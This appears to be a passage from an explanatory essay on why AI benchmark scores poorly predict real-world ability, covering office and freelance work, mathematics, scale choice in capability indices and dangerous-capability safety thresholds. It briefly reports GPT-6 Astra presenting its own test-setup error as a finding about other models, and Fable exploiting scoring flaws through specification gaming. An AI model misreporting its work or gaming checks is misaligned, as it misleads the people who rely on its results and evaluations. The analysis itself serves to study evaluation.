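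The gap between 65% and zero arises partly because success means meeting every requirement. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only about once in 75 attempts. Some mistakes also matter more than others. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about the models.

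Epoch AI had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and the organisation now partly automates that step. A small improvement in score can therefore matter a lot to an employer if it makes the output acceptable without correction, while a much larger improvement below that point may save little time. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer or competing models also fell short of the employee standard, including the two that led Epoch AI's own capability index.

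The gap is even larger in freelance work. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as product design and game development, and judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By mid-2026 the figure was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*.

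### Mathematics

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the pseudonymous writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

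djbinder found no support for the objection that AI is mainly good at searching for counterexamples, which can disprove a conjecture without much theory. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

The benchmark correctly suggested that models had become very strong at research-level mathematics, but nobody could have calculated from a 98% score that 32 of djbinder's 100 open problems would be resolved.

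The count also differs from the field trials because it includes any problem that anyone solved, using the best models and as many attempts as they could make. Hong and Kleinman's trial measured how ordinary beginners did with a chatbot. If 77 beginners had each spent eight weeks on an open problem with a mid-2025 model, few would have solved one.

### Why is mathematics different?

The contrast is partly due to differences between model generations, since the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and the mathematical results came a year later. But GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short when Epoch AI tested it on office work in the same month that mathematicians were announcing AI proofs.

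A more important difference is whether the AI system can check its own results quickly and reliably. When it writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. With 500 independent attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and the checker can identify the correct proof. If the system instead wrote 500 research papers and 1% were good, an expert would have to read all of them to find the good ones.

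| Type of work | Who or what checks the result | What a failed attempt costs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer, exactly | Computing time |
| New training method | A test score that varies between runs | Many hours of processor time |
| Research paper | Experts, who may disagree | Days of an expert's time |
| Change to a software project | Automated tests, then maintainers | A developer's time |
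| Laboratory procedure | Instruments, after the work is done | Days of manual work |

An objective check is not enough for a model to succeed by trial and error if each attempt is slow. In the laboratory trial, instruments measured the results precisely, but a person had to spend days at the bench before there was anything to measure, so the model could not try 500 procedures and keep the one that worked.

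The check also has to be hard to pass without doing the task well. Owen and Bye's task had an automatic score, but it varied by chance. If equally good training runs differ with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 will on average be about 1.9 points above the mean. An agent can thus appear to improve a method just by rerunning it and keeping the best score. Proof checking avoids this problem because an invalid proof fails every time. Models can also exploit flaws in the scoring. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that when researchers asked models to beat the human record for training a small image classifier quickly, Fable cut the record time by 7.6% but also exploited such flaws, so people had to regrade much of its work.

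Such flaws are common in agent benchmarks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 15 of them in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* and found cases in which agents got credit without using the intended ability. On a task to design an efficient sorting network, one agent received full marks by reproducing a published design, so a high score on that task is no evidence that an agent can design something new.

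These differences suggest that real results will probably follow high test scores soonest in work where a system can make many attempts and a reliable check picks out the good ones, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Where the work depends on human judgement, a novice's skill or slow physical steps, forecasters need to measure the whole activity.

### Do equal gains in score mean equal gains in ability?

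Even a test of the right ability may not show how much a model has improved. If three models score 40%, 60% and 80%, the third is probably the best, but the two 20-point gains may not be equal improvements. The problems that separate the second model from the third could be much harder than those that separate the first from the second.

Capability indices don't remove this problem. Suppose a benchmark on such an index has a difficulty D of 2 and a steepness of 1. Replacing each model's capability C with e^C, and D with e^D, gives a different scale with exactly the same predictions:

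| Model | Capability on first scale (C) | Capability on second scale (e^C) | Predicted score on either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Y | 2 | 7.4 | 50% |
| Z | 3 | 20.1 | 73% |

The models improve by equal steps on the first scale, but on the second, the step from Y to Z is 2.7 times as large as the step from X to Y. Both scales fit every benchmark result equally well, so the results can't be used to determine which is right, and the designers choose one by convention.

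Two well-known graphs of AI progress show largely the same finding on different scales. Epoch AI's index rises in roughly straight lines, while METR's time horizons rise exponentially. The logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in step with the index, so a straight line on one graph becomes an exponential curve on the other. Neither graph can therefore show whether AI is "really" improving steadily or ever faster. Intelligence tests have the same problem, and psychologists have long argued about whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 equals the step from 115 to 130.

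The choice of scale matters less for claims of a sudden change. If progress on the first scale abruptly goes from 1 unit a year to 2, its speed also doubles at that moment on the second scale. The choice matters more over longer periods, because steady progress on the first scale looks like acceleration on the second. METR's estimate that the speed of progress has doubled compares periods of a year or more, so it depends partly on the scale.

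A change in the tests could also make progress appear to accelerate. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards focus on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models released around then. If these benchmarks separate models more sharply than older ones, progress will seem to speed up when they enter the index. METR's early tasks had a similar change, from very short software actions to longer projects, so agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of acceleration than it appears.

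A capability index can show which of two models will probably do better on similar tests, and it can predict a missing benchmark score. Separate indices for different fields can correct a misleading overall ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software by 164 to 167. To find out how large a difference is in practice, it is better to measure outcomes directly, such as hours saved, the share of work that clients accept, or the number of vulnerabilities found.

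### What follows for safety thresholds?

To decide whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, evaluators have to judge what it can do. Ranking it against other models is rarely enough, though it may be if the model is weaker than an older one that has proved safe in use. A frontier model is usually stronger than all earlier models, so evaluators have to connect its scores with some result outside the tests.

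The laboratory trial provides such a connection, but only for models from mid-2025. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-6 Astra scores 166, but we can't convert that 16-point difference into a success rate in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Later models, better tools and more experienced users could all change the results, and someone would have to repeat the trial to measure their effects.

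Developers introduce safeguards too early when a benchmark overstates how much a model helps novices, and too late when a poor test setup hides the model's abilities. Simple knowledge tests are therefore most useful for ruling out danger, because a model that fails them despite good elicitation probably can't guide someone through the harder practical work. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is dangerous, and frontier models now pass most of them.

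Anthropic faced this problem in November 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. It judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

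This doubt seems justified, because the higher threshold depends on the ability to produce something new. In the studies of AI research, success at well-defined tasks predicted that ability poorly. A negative result for the current model can also come shortly before a large improvement, as it did on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Evaluators could learn more by adapting Kirgis's method to harmless biology. They would give a model the question from an unpublished study, ask the original scientists to judge its plan, and repeat this with each new model. This would test open-ended research directly, though still without laboratory work.

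Some safety judgements already depend on more than a score. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated certain runs. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. That range spans almost ten doublings, or about three years of progress at the latest reported rate. METR considered none of its figures robust, but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's published account, which makes it harder for outsiders to assess METR's reasons.

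Developers can allow for such uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the threshold, but it is hard to choose a margin in index points, because five points might represent years of work on one dangerous ability and a single training run on another. A margin based on tasks is easier to justify. For example, a developer could strengthen its safeguards once a model can do most of the steps in a dangerous project. The margin also has to cover any gains the model's successors might make before the next round of tests. If AI research has doubled the pace of progress, a developer that tests every six months now needs a margin that would once have covered a year.
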